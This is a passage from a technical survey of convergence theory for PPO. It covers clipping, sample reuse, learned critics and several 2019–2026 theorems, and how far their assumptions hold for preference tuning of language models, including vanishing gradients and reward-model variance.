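Neural networks share parameters in far more complicated ways, and general theorems about them promise correspondingly less. In their 2026 review of the literature, Döring and colleagues associate convergence to global optima with strong assumptions such as a tabular softmax policy. Their own assumptions allow a general policy, provided that rewards are bounded and that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. For exact gradient ascent with a small enough step size, these assumptions yield the standard result

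$$\min_{c<C}\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_c)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,(J_{\max} - J(\theta_0))}{\eta\,C}$$

after $C$ steps, where $J$ is the expected total reward without a KL term and $J_{\max}$ is its highest attainable value. This bounds the gradient rather than the gap to $J_{\max}$, and the three-response policy that settles at 0.8 satisfies it.

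## What has been proved about PPO itself?

Convergence theorems for policy gradient methods assume that each step follows the gradient at the current policy, or an unbiased estimate of it. PPO does this only for the first step on each batch. Its later steps reuse old samples, clipping removes part of the gradient, and the advantages come from a critic that is still learning. Theorists have nonetheless proved convergence for several versions of PPO since 2019, by changing the algorithm or by assuming that the resulting errors stay small.

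### The clipped objective

Schulman and colleagues defined the objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that generated the current batch and $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

measures how much more likely the action has become since then. PPO maximises the batch average of

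$$\min\Big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}\big(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat A_t\Big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is +1, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is −1, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. If the probability of a token with positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the ratio is outside the interval, but the minimum in the formula leaves this case unclipped by design. The token keeps its full gradient, so training can raise its probability again.

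### One update cycle

PPO repeats the following cycle, here in the form that Döring and colleagues analyse.

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and let it generate $n$ rollouts of $H$ steps each. For a language model, a rollout is a response and a step is a token.
2. Estimate the advantage of every step with the help of the critic, and put all $N = nH$ steps into one buffer.
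3. Shuffle the buffer, cut it into $m$ minibatches, and take one gradient step on each. This is one epoch. Run $K$ epochs, with a new shuffle each time.
4. Discard the buffer and start again.

With 64 responses of 100 tokens, split into ten minibatches and reused for four epochs, PPO updates the policy 40 times per cycle. Only the first update starts from the policy that generated the responses.

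The advantage estimates in the second step usually come from generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let $V$ be the critic's prediction of future reward and $R_t$ the reward at step $t$. GAE computes the surprise at each step, $\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

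At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies on the critic for everything after the next step. At $\lambda = 1$, most of the critic's predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is noisier but depends less on the critic.

### Why the ordinary proof breaks

The standard convergence proof for gradient ascent rests on one inequality. Suppose that $\nabla J$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Then a step of size $\eta \le 1/L$ in any direction $g$ gives

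$$J(\theta + \eta g) \;\ge\; J(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta) - g\|^2.$$

If $g$ is the exact gradient, the last term vanishes and every step increases $J$ until the gradient is zero. Since $J$ is bounded above, the gradient must become small at some point. For any other $g$, the proof requires a bound on the last term.

Reusing samples makes that term hard to bound. An unbiased estimate of the gradient at the current parameters $\theta$ from responses sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ must weight each token by the product of the ratios of all tokens up to and including it, because the earlier tokens determine how likely the policy was to reach that state. If every ratio is 1.1, the product over 100 tokens is about 13,800, and estimates with such weights are too noisy to be useful. PPO keeps only the token's own ratio and uses the old policy's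 advantages. Both shortcuts bias the gradient, though neither adds bias in the bandit setting. From the second epoch on, the parameters also depend on the samples used to estimate the next gradient, so the estimate can be biased even when the formula would be unbiased for fixed parameters.

Clipping adds another bias by removing the gradients of some samples. Whether it removes a sample's gradient depends on the ratio of two policies, both produced by stochastic training. Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, point out that no standard inequality describes how this ratio evolves. The objective's gradient also jumps where the ratio equals $1\pm\epsilon$. At $\pi_{\text{old}}$, however, every ratio is 1, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses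 this fact to prove that a clipped method with Gaussian sampling, fixed covariance and exact expectations converges to a stationary point.

The learned critic is the remaining difficulty. Its errors bias the advantage estimates and therefore the policy gradient. Each policy update also changes the values the critic should predict, so a proof cannot first show that the critic converges and then treat it as fixed.

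### Why clipping does not hold the policy in place

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, which is TRPO's limit on the size of each update. The approximation is loose because clipping flattens the objective, which removes the incentive for a larger update but does not prevent one.

In a simple example, one prompt has two responses, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.5 each. If the log-odds of A are the only parameter, the gradient of the clipped objective is 0.25. A step of size 10 raises the log-odds to 2.5 and the probability of A to 0.92, which makes the ratio 1.85 for A and 0.15 for B. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, both ratios are far outside the clipping interval and the gradient is zero. Clipping didn't prevent the step, because every ratio was 1 beforehand, and clipping doesn't pull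 the policy back afterwards.

A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but doesn't solve the problem. Neural networks share weights across tokens, so gradients from other tokens can keep moving a ratio that has already left the interval. Clipping also applies only to the actions in the batch, so the probabilities of other actions can change by any factor. Su, Pan and colleagues make this criticism for language models in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, saying that reinforcement learning often pushes the policy beyond the trust region. Jin and colleagues say that ratios can become arbitrarily large even late in training.

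### The convergence theorems

The table below covers seven results. The earliest is in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019). *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai, Zhang and Wen) appeared in 2025. The two newest, both from 2026, are in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues) and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues). Rates for stationary points refer to the squared gradient, and those for the best policy to the gap in expected reward.

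| Result | Algorithm analysed | Main assumptions | Rate | Converges to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019 | KL penalty instead of clipping | Very wide networks for policy and critic | Sublinear | Best policy |
| Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023 | Clipping by mirror descent, then regression | Wide two-layer networks, good coverage of states | $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations | Best policy, for the best iterate |
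| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | Clipped ratio, several steps per batch | Smooth action probabilities, suitable step sizes | Almost sure, with a rate for the gradient | Stationary point, up to estimation bias |
| Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025 | PPO-Clip without reshuffled reuse | Action probabilities bounded away from zero | Finite-time bound | Best policy |
| Döring and colleagues, February 2026 | Symmetric clipping, reshuffled epochs | Bounded and smooth $\nabla\log\pi$, bounded advantage bias | $1/\sqrt{C}$ after $C$ cycles, plus error floors | Stationary point |
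| Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | Clipping, reuse and a critic trained alongside | Critic can match true values, limited KL per batch | $T^{-2/5}$ after $T$ updates | Stationary point, with an accurate critic |
| Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026 | KL penalty to a moving reference, no clipping | Log-linear policy, reward linear in the same features | Gap $\Delta$ after order $\Delta^{-3}$ steps | Best policy |

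The two earliest theorems prove convergence to the best policy by splitting PPO's single update into two steps. The first step computes a better policy as a table of probabilities, and the second trains a network to imitate the table. Liu, Cai and colleagues penalise KL divergence from the old policy in the first step. In each state, the penalised objective has an exact maximiser, which multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the action's estimated value, just as $\pi^*$ reweights the reference. This is mirror descent, and for a tabular policy it coincides with the natural-gradient step. Very wide networks can approximate these updates closely enough for the tabular argument to still hold. Jin and colleagues note that the resulting algorithm no longer contains the ratio between the new and old policies, so the theorem does not cover clipping.

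Huang, Hsieh and colleagues bring clipping back by way of classification. They use the fact that the gradient of the clipped objective is the negative gradient of a weighted hinge loss,

$$|A|\,\max\big\{0,\;\epsilon - \text{sign}(A)\,(\rho - 1)\big\}.$$

The label is the sign of the advantage, the classifier's output is $\rho-1$, and the loss reaches zero once the ratio $\rho$ has moved from 1 by $\epsilon$ in the direction of that sign. The algorithm takes a few mirror-descent steps on this loss, directly on the action probabilities. Each step multiplies a probability by the exponential of minus the step size times the loss's gradient with respect to that probability, then renormalises. The algorithm then fits a network to the resulting policy by least squares, on actions drawn uniformly at random.

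In this bound, a step size of $T^{-\alpha}$ makes the optimisation error shrink like $T^{-(1-\alpha)}$ and the error from the step size shrink like $T^{-\alpha}$. The two balance at $\alpha = 1/2$, which gives the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate. The clipping range $\epsilon$ affects only a constant, because it determines how many inner steps have any effect but not their size.

For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, with exact advantages, they also prove that the values converge to the optimal ones if every state–action pair appears infinitely often and each batch contains a state at most once, but they give no convergence rate. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ theorem requires networks that can represent the action values of every policy, and a bound on how much more often the optimal policy visits any state than the policies in training do. It also applies to an algorithm that differs substantially from standard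 PPO, which has no regression step and trains on actions from its own policy.

Jin and colleagues analyse the clipped ratio itself, with a fixed number of gradient steps per batch. They assume only that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that rewards are bounded. They don't need $\nabla\log\pi$ to be bounded, an assumption that fails for neural networks in general. They prove that clipping affects only rare actions when steps are small, because a smooth function that cannot go below zero must be nearly flat where it is close to zero. The gradient of a probability $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{2L_\pi\,\pi}$, where $L_\pi$ is the smoothness constant. A move of length $s$ therefore changes the probability by at most about $s\sqrt{2L_\pi\,\pi}$, and the ratio can change by 20% only if $\pi$ is below about $50\,L_\pi s^2$. With $L_\pi = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, clipping can affect only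 actions with probabilities below about 0.5%. Such actions contribute little to the average gradient, so the error from clipping vanishes as the steps shrink.

If the advantage estimates are unbiased and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. With biased estimates, the gradient keeps returning to a neighbourhood of zero whose size depends on the bias. The theorem covers an algorithm close to PPO, but the policy that algorithm reaches may be poor.

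The 2025 theorem by Liu, Dai and colleagues closes that gap in a special case. According to Döring and colleagues, it relies on action probabilities staying bounded away from zero, so that gradient domination applies. The probability of the best action, which weakened the bandit inequality of Mei and colleagues, then can't become arbitrarily small.

### Reuse as a bias that grows with distance

None of the four theorems up to 2025 covers reshuffled epochs on a fixed buffer, which is how people run PPO. Döring and colleagues treat the extra steps on the buffer as biased gradient ascent. They make two small changes to the algorithm. Their clipping rule removes a sample whenever its ratio leaves the interval, whatever the sign of the advantage, and their gradient keeps the discount factors that implementations usually drop. They also leave out the KL penalty.

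Let $g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})$ be the average PPO gradient at $\theta$ when the data come from $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Their central estimate is

$$\big\|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\big\| \;\le\; R\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\|$$

for some constant $R$. To see why, start without clipping. As in the improvement bound behind TRPO, the error comes only from the different states that the two policies visit, and if $\nabla\log\pi$ is bounded, it is at most proportional to the distance between the parameters. Clipping fits into the same bound. The average of $|\rho-1|$ is also at most proportional to that distance, and the share of samples outside the interval cannot exceed this average divided by $\epsilon$.

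A bound on training then takes two more lines. Let each cycle consist of $K$ steps with exact surrogate gradients, and let $G$ be an upper limit on their length. After $e$ steps the policy has moved at most $e\eta G$, so the bias is at most $R\,e\,\eta\,G$. Put this into the ascent inequality, average over the steps $e = 0,\dots,K-1$ and over $C$ cycles, and use the fact that the average of $e^2$ is $(K-1)(2K-1)/6$:

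$$\min\,\|\nabla J\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta\,C K} \;+\; \frac{\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2}{6}.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the initial value and the best attainable one, the minimum is over all steps, and $\eta$ must be below $1/L$. More reuse shrinks the first term and increases the second. Suppose $\Delta_0 = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$, $C = 1000$ and $RG = 5$.

| Steps per cycle, $K$ | Optimisation term | Bias term | Bound |
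|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.194 | 0.206 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 1.284 | 1.289 |

Four steps per cycle reduce the bound by a factor of more than three without new samples. Five steps give the smallest bound here, and with 16 or more the bound is larger than with no reuse. At 40 steps this argument guarantees little, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove that training would go worse.

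The best $K$ is approximately

$$K_* = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\frac{3\Delta_0}{C\,R^2G^2}\Big)^{1/3},$$

so the product $\eta K$ is what matters, and halving the learning rate doubles the best number of steps. With this choice the bound is about $(3\Delta_0 RG/C)^{2/3}$ whatever the learning rate, as long as it is small. Reuse therefore compensates for a learning rate that is too low, which Döring and colleagues offer as an explanation of PPO's success. It has no such advantage when the learning rate is already well chosen. If the objective in the example were smooth enough for $\eta = 0.1$, a single step per cycle would give a bound of 0.02, better than any amount of reuse at $\eta = 0.01$. In practice nobody knows $L$, and people choose small learning rates to be safe.

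The theorem for actual PPO replaces exact gradients with sampled ones. With $K$ now counting epochs of $m$ minibatches each, and $\eta$ below $1/(Lm)$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta\,CKm} + c_1(\eta Km)^2 + \frac{c_2\,\eta Km}{\epsilon} + \frac{12\sigma^2}{N} + 12H^2\Pi^2 b^2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, $\sigma^2$ measures the sampling noise, $\Pi$ is the upper limit on $\|\nabla\log\pi\|$, and $b$ is the largest bias of the advantage estimates. The first three terms express the same trade-off as before, and with the best $K$ they shrink like $1/\sqrt{C}$. The third comes from clipping, and it is larger for a narrower interval.

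The last two terms don't shrink with more cycles. The sampling term remains because every step in a cycle uses the same $N$ samples, so more epochs repeat their error and only a larger buffer reduces it. The critic term remains because a biased advantage moves the policy in a slightly wrong direction however long training lasts. It also grows with the square of the rollout length. For rollouts of 100 steps, with $\Pi = 1$ and an advantage bias of 0.01, the critic term is 12, while most of the values in the table are below 1. Döring and colleagues call all the constants huge and recommend the theorem for its structure rather than its numbers.

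Work on the critic assumption also revealed a flaw in how implementations cut GAE off at the end of a rollout. GAE mixes advantage estimates that look one, two, three or more steps ahead, with weights that fall geometrically. Near the end, the longer estimates don't exist, and all of their weight goes to the longest one available. With $\lambda = 0.95$, that estimate gets 63% of the weight ten steps before the end. With the weight spread over the available estimates and early termination accounted for, PPO learned to land a simulated spacecraft substantially faster, averaged over 20 runs. This improvement is separate from the convergence theorem, which takes the quality of the advantages as given.

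### A critic that learns at the same time

Su, Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that the advantages have a fixed maximum bias and also analyze the critic's training. In their version of PPO, each minibatch updates both the policy and the critic, and the critic learns from observed returns. They bound the average squared gradient, $X$, together with the critic's average squared error, $Y$. The error is the distance between the critic's weights and the ideal weights for the current policy.

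Each of these errors feeds the other. Leaving out constants, the bounds have the form

$$X \le A + a\,Y, \qquad Y \le U + d\,X,$$

where $A$ and $U$ collect the errors that each network would have on its own. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $(1-ad)\,X \le A + aU$, which limits $X$ only if $ad < 1$. With the constants restored, their condition is $\chi = 10\,ad < 1$, and the feedback multiplies the other errors by $1/(1-\chi)$.

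The coefficient $\chi$ is proportional to the square of the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's. If $\chi$ is 0.9, the multiplier is 10. Halving the ratio reduces $\chi$ to 0.225 and the multiplier to 1.3. This supports the common advice to let the critic learn faster than the policy, though the condition is only sufficient, so violating it doesn't imply that training diverges. At $\lambda = 1$, $\chi$ is zero because the critic only subtracts a number that depends on the state, and an error in that number cancels out of the average gradient.

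Even with little feedback, the bound on the squared gradient has an error floor. One part comes from reusing a finite batch. The other two depend on a KL budget $\kappa$, the largest average divergence that the policy may reach from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ before the next batch. Their sum is

$$8\,\Pi^2 A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\,\Big[\big(1+\sqrt{H}\big)^2 + \big(1+1/\epsilon\big)^2\Big],$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage estimate, and the bound includes four times this sum. The first bracket comes from the drift between the old and new policies and the second from clipping. Narrowing the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the second bracket from 36 to 121. At a fixed KL budget, a narrower interval may discard more samples, and the proof counts each discarded sample as an error. Su, Liu and colleagues caution that this concerns their upper bound and need not describe the actual bias.

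For 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the floor contributes about $5{,}000\,\kappa\,\Pi^2A_{\max}^2$ to the bound. If the true advantages also stay below $A_{\max}$, the squared gradient can never exceed $\Pi^2A_{\max}^2$, so the theorem is informative only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.0002.

The floor disappears only if the settings change with the length of the run. For a run of $T$ updates, Su, Liu and colleagues set the policy's learning rate $\eta$ proportional to $T^{-3/5}$ and the critic's to $T^{-2/5}$, shrink the KL budget in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$, and increase the batch size at least as fast as $T^{2/5}$. The optimisation error is then of order $1/(\eta T)$, the critic's noise is proportional to its learning rate, and the error from the moving target is proportional to the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's, so all three shrink as $T^{-2/5}$. Halving the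 bound takes about 5.7 times as many updates and at least 11 times as many fresh rollouts.

This theorem covers more of PPO's parts than the others do, but it requires strong conditions on the critic. The critic must be able to match the true values of every policy that training visits, and its loss must be well behaved around the best weights. The policy must also give every relevant action at least a fixed minimum probability. The experiments, on problems of two and eight steps, illustrate the feedback between critic and clipping but don't test the predicted rate. In the eight-step problem, clipping never took effect with 16 updates per batch. It did with 64, and a slowly learning critic then distorted the clipped updates about five times as much as a fast one.

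### Reaching the best policy with a moving reference

The theorems by Döring and colleagues and by Su, Liu and colleagues guarantee convergence only to stationary points. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy for PPO-like algorithms that treat each whole response as one action and use no critic. They measure a model's starting quality by its coverage, the expected number of samples needed to get a best response, averaged over prompts.

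They first show that good coverage at the start isn't enough for ordinary policy gradient. In a one-prompt example with a starting coverage of at most 6, exact gradient ascent raises the expected reward at every step while the probability of the best response collapses. The number of steps needed to come within $\Delta$ of the highest reward then grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$. A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward is too weak to stop the collapse. Like the one from Li and colleagues, this lower bound covers PPO with one exact step per batch.

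Their remedy is to take the current policy as the new reference in each round, then maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from it. If every round were solved exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. This is the optimal policy for the original KL-regularised objective with a penalty of $\beta/t$, so each round weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. The gap to the highest reward is at most $\beta/t$ times the logarithm of the starting coverage. With $\beta = 1$ and a coverage of 6, this bound falls below 0.01 after 180 rounds. The target here is the highest reward, whereas preference tuning normally aims at the optimum for one fixed $\beta$.

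Real rounds are only approximate, and the main theorem allows for this as long as each round ends close enough to its own optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues then show that a PPO variant without clipping achieves this when the policy is log-linear and the reward is a linear function of the same features. It collects one batch per round, reuses it for several gradient steps, and corrects for the old policy with the ratio. The total number of gradient steps is of order

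$$\frac{\text{coverage}\times B^3}{\Delta^3}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ is the largest feature length times the length of the reward's coefficient vector. The proof sets $\beta = B$, and this strong penalty keeps every ratio below a fixed constant throughout the round. The KL penalty thus does the work that people usually credit to clipping.

Their second variant adds clipping and works for much more general policies. Clipping limits how much any single sample can contribute, so the necessary batch size depends on the clipping range rather than on how large the ratios become. With rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem uses $\beta = 1$ and clips ratios only outside the range from 0.14 to 7.4, which is far wider than the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the earlier examples. It also assumes that each round finds a policy close to the maximum of the clipped objective. Huang, Jiang and colleagues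 leave to future work the question of how gradient steps would find such a policy while clipping is active.

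## Do the PPO theorems cover language model training?

A language model fits the basic setting of the PPO theorems because it chooses from finitely many tokens and its responses have a maximum length. The other assumptions concern the network, the critic and the details of each update, and a typical preference-tuning run violates several of them. The table lists the main assumptions behind the 2026 theorems by Döring and colleagues and Su and colleagues, which come closest to PPO as used in practice, though not every theorem requires all of them.

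| Assumption | Status in a preference-tuning run | What one can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rewards | Holds if developers clip or rescale the scores | The range of the scores |
| Fixed reward | Holds for a frozen reward model, but not for the KL penalty | How much the penalty changes within a batch |
| Smooth objective and bounded $\nabla\log\pi$ | Plausible near the current weights, with unknown constants | Values at the weights that training visits |
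| Critic that can match the true values | Unlikely to hold exactly | Errors on sampled partial responses |
| Well-behaved critic loss | Fails for networks with redundant weights | Little |
| Minimum probability for every token | Holds only with a tiny minimum | Token probabilities in sampled contexts |
| Unnormalised advantages | Fails in many implementations | Visible in the code |
| Plain gradient steps | Fails, because most runs use the Adam optimiser | Visible in the code |

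### Smoothness, rewards and the critic

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has norm at most $\sqrt2$. Whether $\nabla\log\pi$ is bounded therefore depends on how quickly the logits change with the weights, and Su and colleagues point out that bounded logits do not guarantee a bounded gradient. If the network is smooth and the weights stay in a bounded region, a finite bound exists, but without its value nobody can check that the learning rate is below the limit in the theorems.

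A frozen reward model gives a response the same score throughout training, but implementations often subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from that score, and this penalty changes with every update. The change does not affect the expected gradient on the first step of a batch, because differentiating the penalty adds only a multiple of the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero. Later steps use an outdated penalty, and the bound of Döring and colleagues does not include the resulting error. Some developers also retrain the reward model on new preferences between rounds, so each round has a different objective.

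Su and colleagues say their strongest conditions are those on the critic. The critic's loss must grow with the distance between its weights and one chosen set of ideal weights. Suppose a critic predicts $w_1w_2$ and the correct value is 1. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(2,\,0.5)$ both predict it exactly, so the loss is the same at both despite the distance between them. Real networks have many such redundancies. Su and colleagues outline a proof that tracks the critic's loss instead, but it requires further assumptions about how the loss changes with the policy. They also allow for a critic that cannot match the true values, which adds an error floor proportional to the square of the mismatch.

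Developers can measure the critic's errors by sampling many continuations of the same partial response and comparing their average reward with the critic's prediction. However, a smaller error does not necessarily mean a better policy. In Su and colleagues' eight-step problem, with clipping on and 64 updates per batch, the average squared error was 0.92 for the slow-learning critic and 0.07 for the fast-learning one, but the policy trained with the slow critic ended with a slightly higher return, 6.02 against 6.00.

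Advantage normalisation rescales each batch of advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the raw advantages are 0.01 and −0.01, the normalised ones are 1 and −1, and a plain gradient step becomes 100 times larger. Su and colleagues exclude normalisation from their theorem and say that it would require a separate bias term.

### How loose the bounds are

In the baseline theorem of Su and colleagues, the error from reusing a finite batch is

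$$\frac{16}{p_{\min}^2}\,\Pi^2A_{\max}^2\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{S}{4B}\Big\},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the minimum token probability, $\Pi$ the upper limit on $\|\nabla\log\pi\|$, $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage estimate, $S$ the number of possible trajectories and $B$ the number of responses in the batch. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most $10^{-5}$, because the probabilities add up to one. The first factor is then at least $1.6\times10^{11}$. That figure is for a model that chooses tokens uniformly at random. In a trained model, a token whose logit is 30 below the highest one has a probability below $10^{-13}$, which raises the factor above $10^{27}$.

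A verified upper limit on the probability ratios can reduce the theorem's factor of $16/p_{\min}^2$. For example, the factor becomes 64 if no ratio ever exceeds 2. Clipping does not guarantee such a limit, because ratios can still leave the clipping interval.

The bound would be uninformative for text even with a perfect ratio limit. There are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the minimum in the formula is 1 for any feasible batch. The bound on the squared gradient includes four times the reuse error, and this term is at least $64\,\Pi^2A_{\max}^2$ when every ratio is exactly 1. Bounded advantages alone already limit the squared gradient to $\Pi^2A_{\max}^2$, which is 1/64 of that.

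Su and colleagues give a refinement for tabular problems that counts combinations of time, state and action instead of complete trajectories. This helps when many trajectories pass through the same few states. In one family of examples, there are $2^H$ action sequences of length $H$ but only $2H-1$ values for the critic to learn, and the full bound grows only polynomially with $H$. In text, however, each partial response is a separate state, and Su and colleagues note that the number of states can also grow exponentially. For three-token responses to a single prompt, the refined term starts to shrink only when the batch exceeds $10^{38}$ responses, compared with $2.5\times10^{14}$ for the baseline term.

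The bound is also uninformative in a much smaller case. For their own two-step experiment, Su and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 7.5 on the average squared gradient, but the largest possible value in that problem is 1/432, or about 0.0023, and the measured average was 0.00028. They say their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO".

None of this implies that PPO fails on language models. The training run may behave well for reasons that the proofs do not capture.

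### Training stops before convergence

Even if all the assumptions held, PPO would converge to a target defined by the learned reward. If the reward model overrates one response by 0.5 and the KL penalty coefficient is $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of producing this response rather than any correctly scored one are too high by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the true reward can eventually fall while the learned one rises, so developers commonly run policy gradient for only a few epochs and stop before it converges. A guarantee about the end of training is little help in predicting the result of such a run, which depends on how quickly the policy improves early on and on which prompts it improves.

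### When a prompt gives no gradient

A policy can be poor on a prompt and still receive almost no gradient from it. Let $V$ be the model's expected reward on the prompt and $s$ the standard deviation of the reward over its responses. Since the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

If $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is never longer than $D$, the length of the gradient is at most $D$ times the average of $|r(y)-V|$, which is at most $Ds$. Suppose the model almost always writes responses with a reward of 0.2, and writes one with a reward of 1 once in a million samples. Then $s$ is 0.0008, so the length of the gradient is at most $0.0008D$, although the expected reward is 0.8 below the best.

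Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound of this kind for autoregressive models. For rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is $6H\,\Gamma s^{2/3}$, where $H$ is the response length and $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the logits change with the weights. They extend the bound to PPO, whose gradient stays close to the ordinary policy gradient while the policy stays close to the one that generated the batch.

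Earlier theory identified vanishing gradients for policies that almost always choose the same action. Language models rarely behave like that, but they can write thousands of different responses that all receive the same low score, which also makes the gradient vanish. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others.

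Razin and colleagues tested this with PPO on the seven datasets of GRUE, a text-generation benchmark, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no variation. In NarrativeQA, the pretrained model often continued the given passage instead of answering the question about it. The correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its change in reward was 0.48 under PPO but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers.

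Poor sampling could also explain these results, so Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate every gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on inputs whose rewards barely varied, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. For a linear model on simplified inputs, they prove that reinforcement learning takes at least on the order of $1/s^2$ time to make the correct label the most likely one, while supervised training takes at most on the order of $\log(1/s)$. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 1,000,000 and 7 when $s=0.001$.

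On NarrativeQA, neither higher sampling temperatures nor entropy bonuses improved PPO's training reward of 0.10. A supervised phase before PPO raised it to 0.54, and a smaller phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps achieved 96% of the full phase's reward. Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already had supervised training, which probably prevents the worst of these failures. The experiments also didn't use rewards learned from human feedback.

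### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The 2025 follow-up extends the argument to reward models. Its main theorem, for exact gradients and infinitely small steps, is that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the initial variance of the learned reward, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing $v$ by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The proof shows that higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

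Reward-model benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly, but accuracy does not determine the variance of the model's scores. A reward model that gives 0.51 to every good response and 0.50 to every bad one ranks them perfectly, but its scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.005. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in their proof gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, so the policy moves to that response quickly.

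They tested the idea on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs and made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing its rankings. After they normalised all scores to the same scale, the variance was 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models, 0.26 for the true reward and 0.11 for the compressed one.

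The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward could work better than the true reward. The correlation between variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own responses. A measure combining variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward signals, including the compressed one, so their exact values mean little.

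High variance was not enough either. In further tests with public reward models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also differed between language models, because the variance depends on the text each language model generates.

Natural policy gradient would avoid the flat regions, but Razin and colleagues call it impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

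### The parts of PPO outside the theorems

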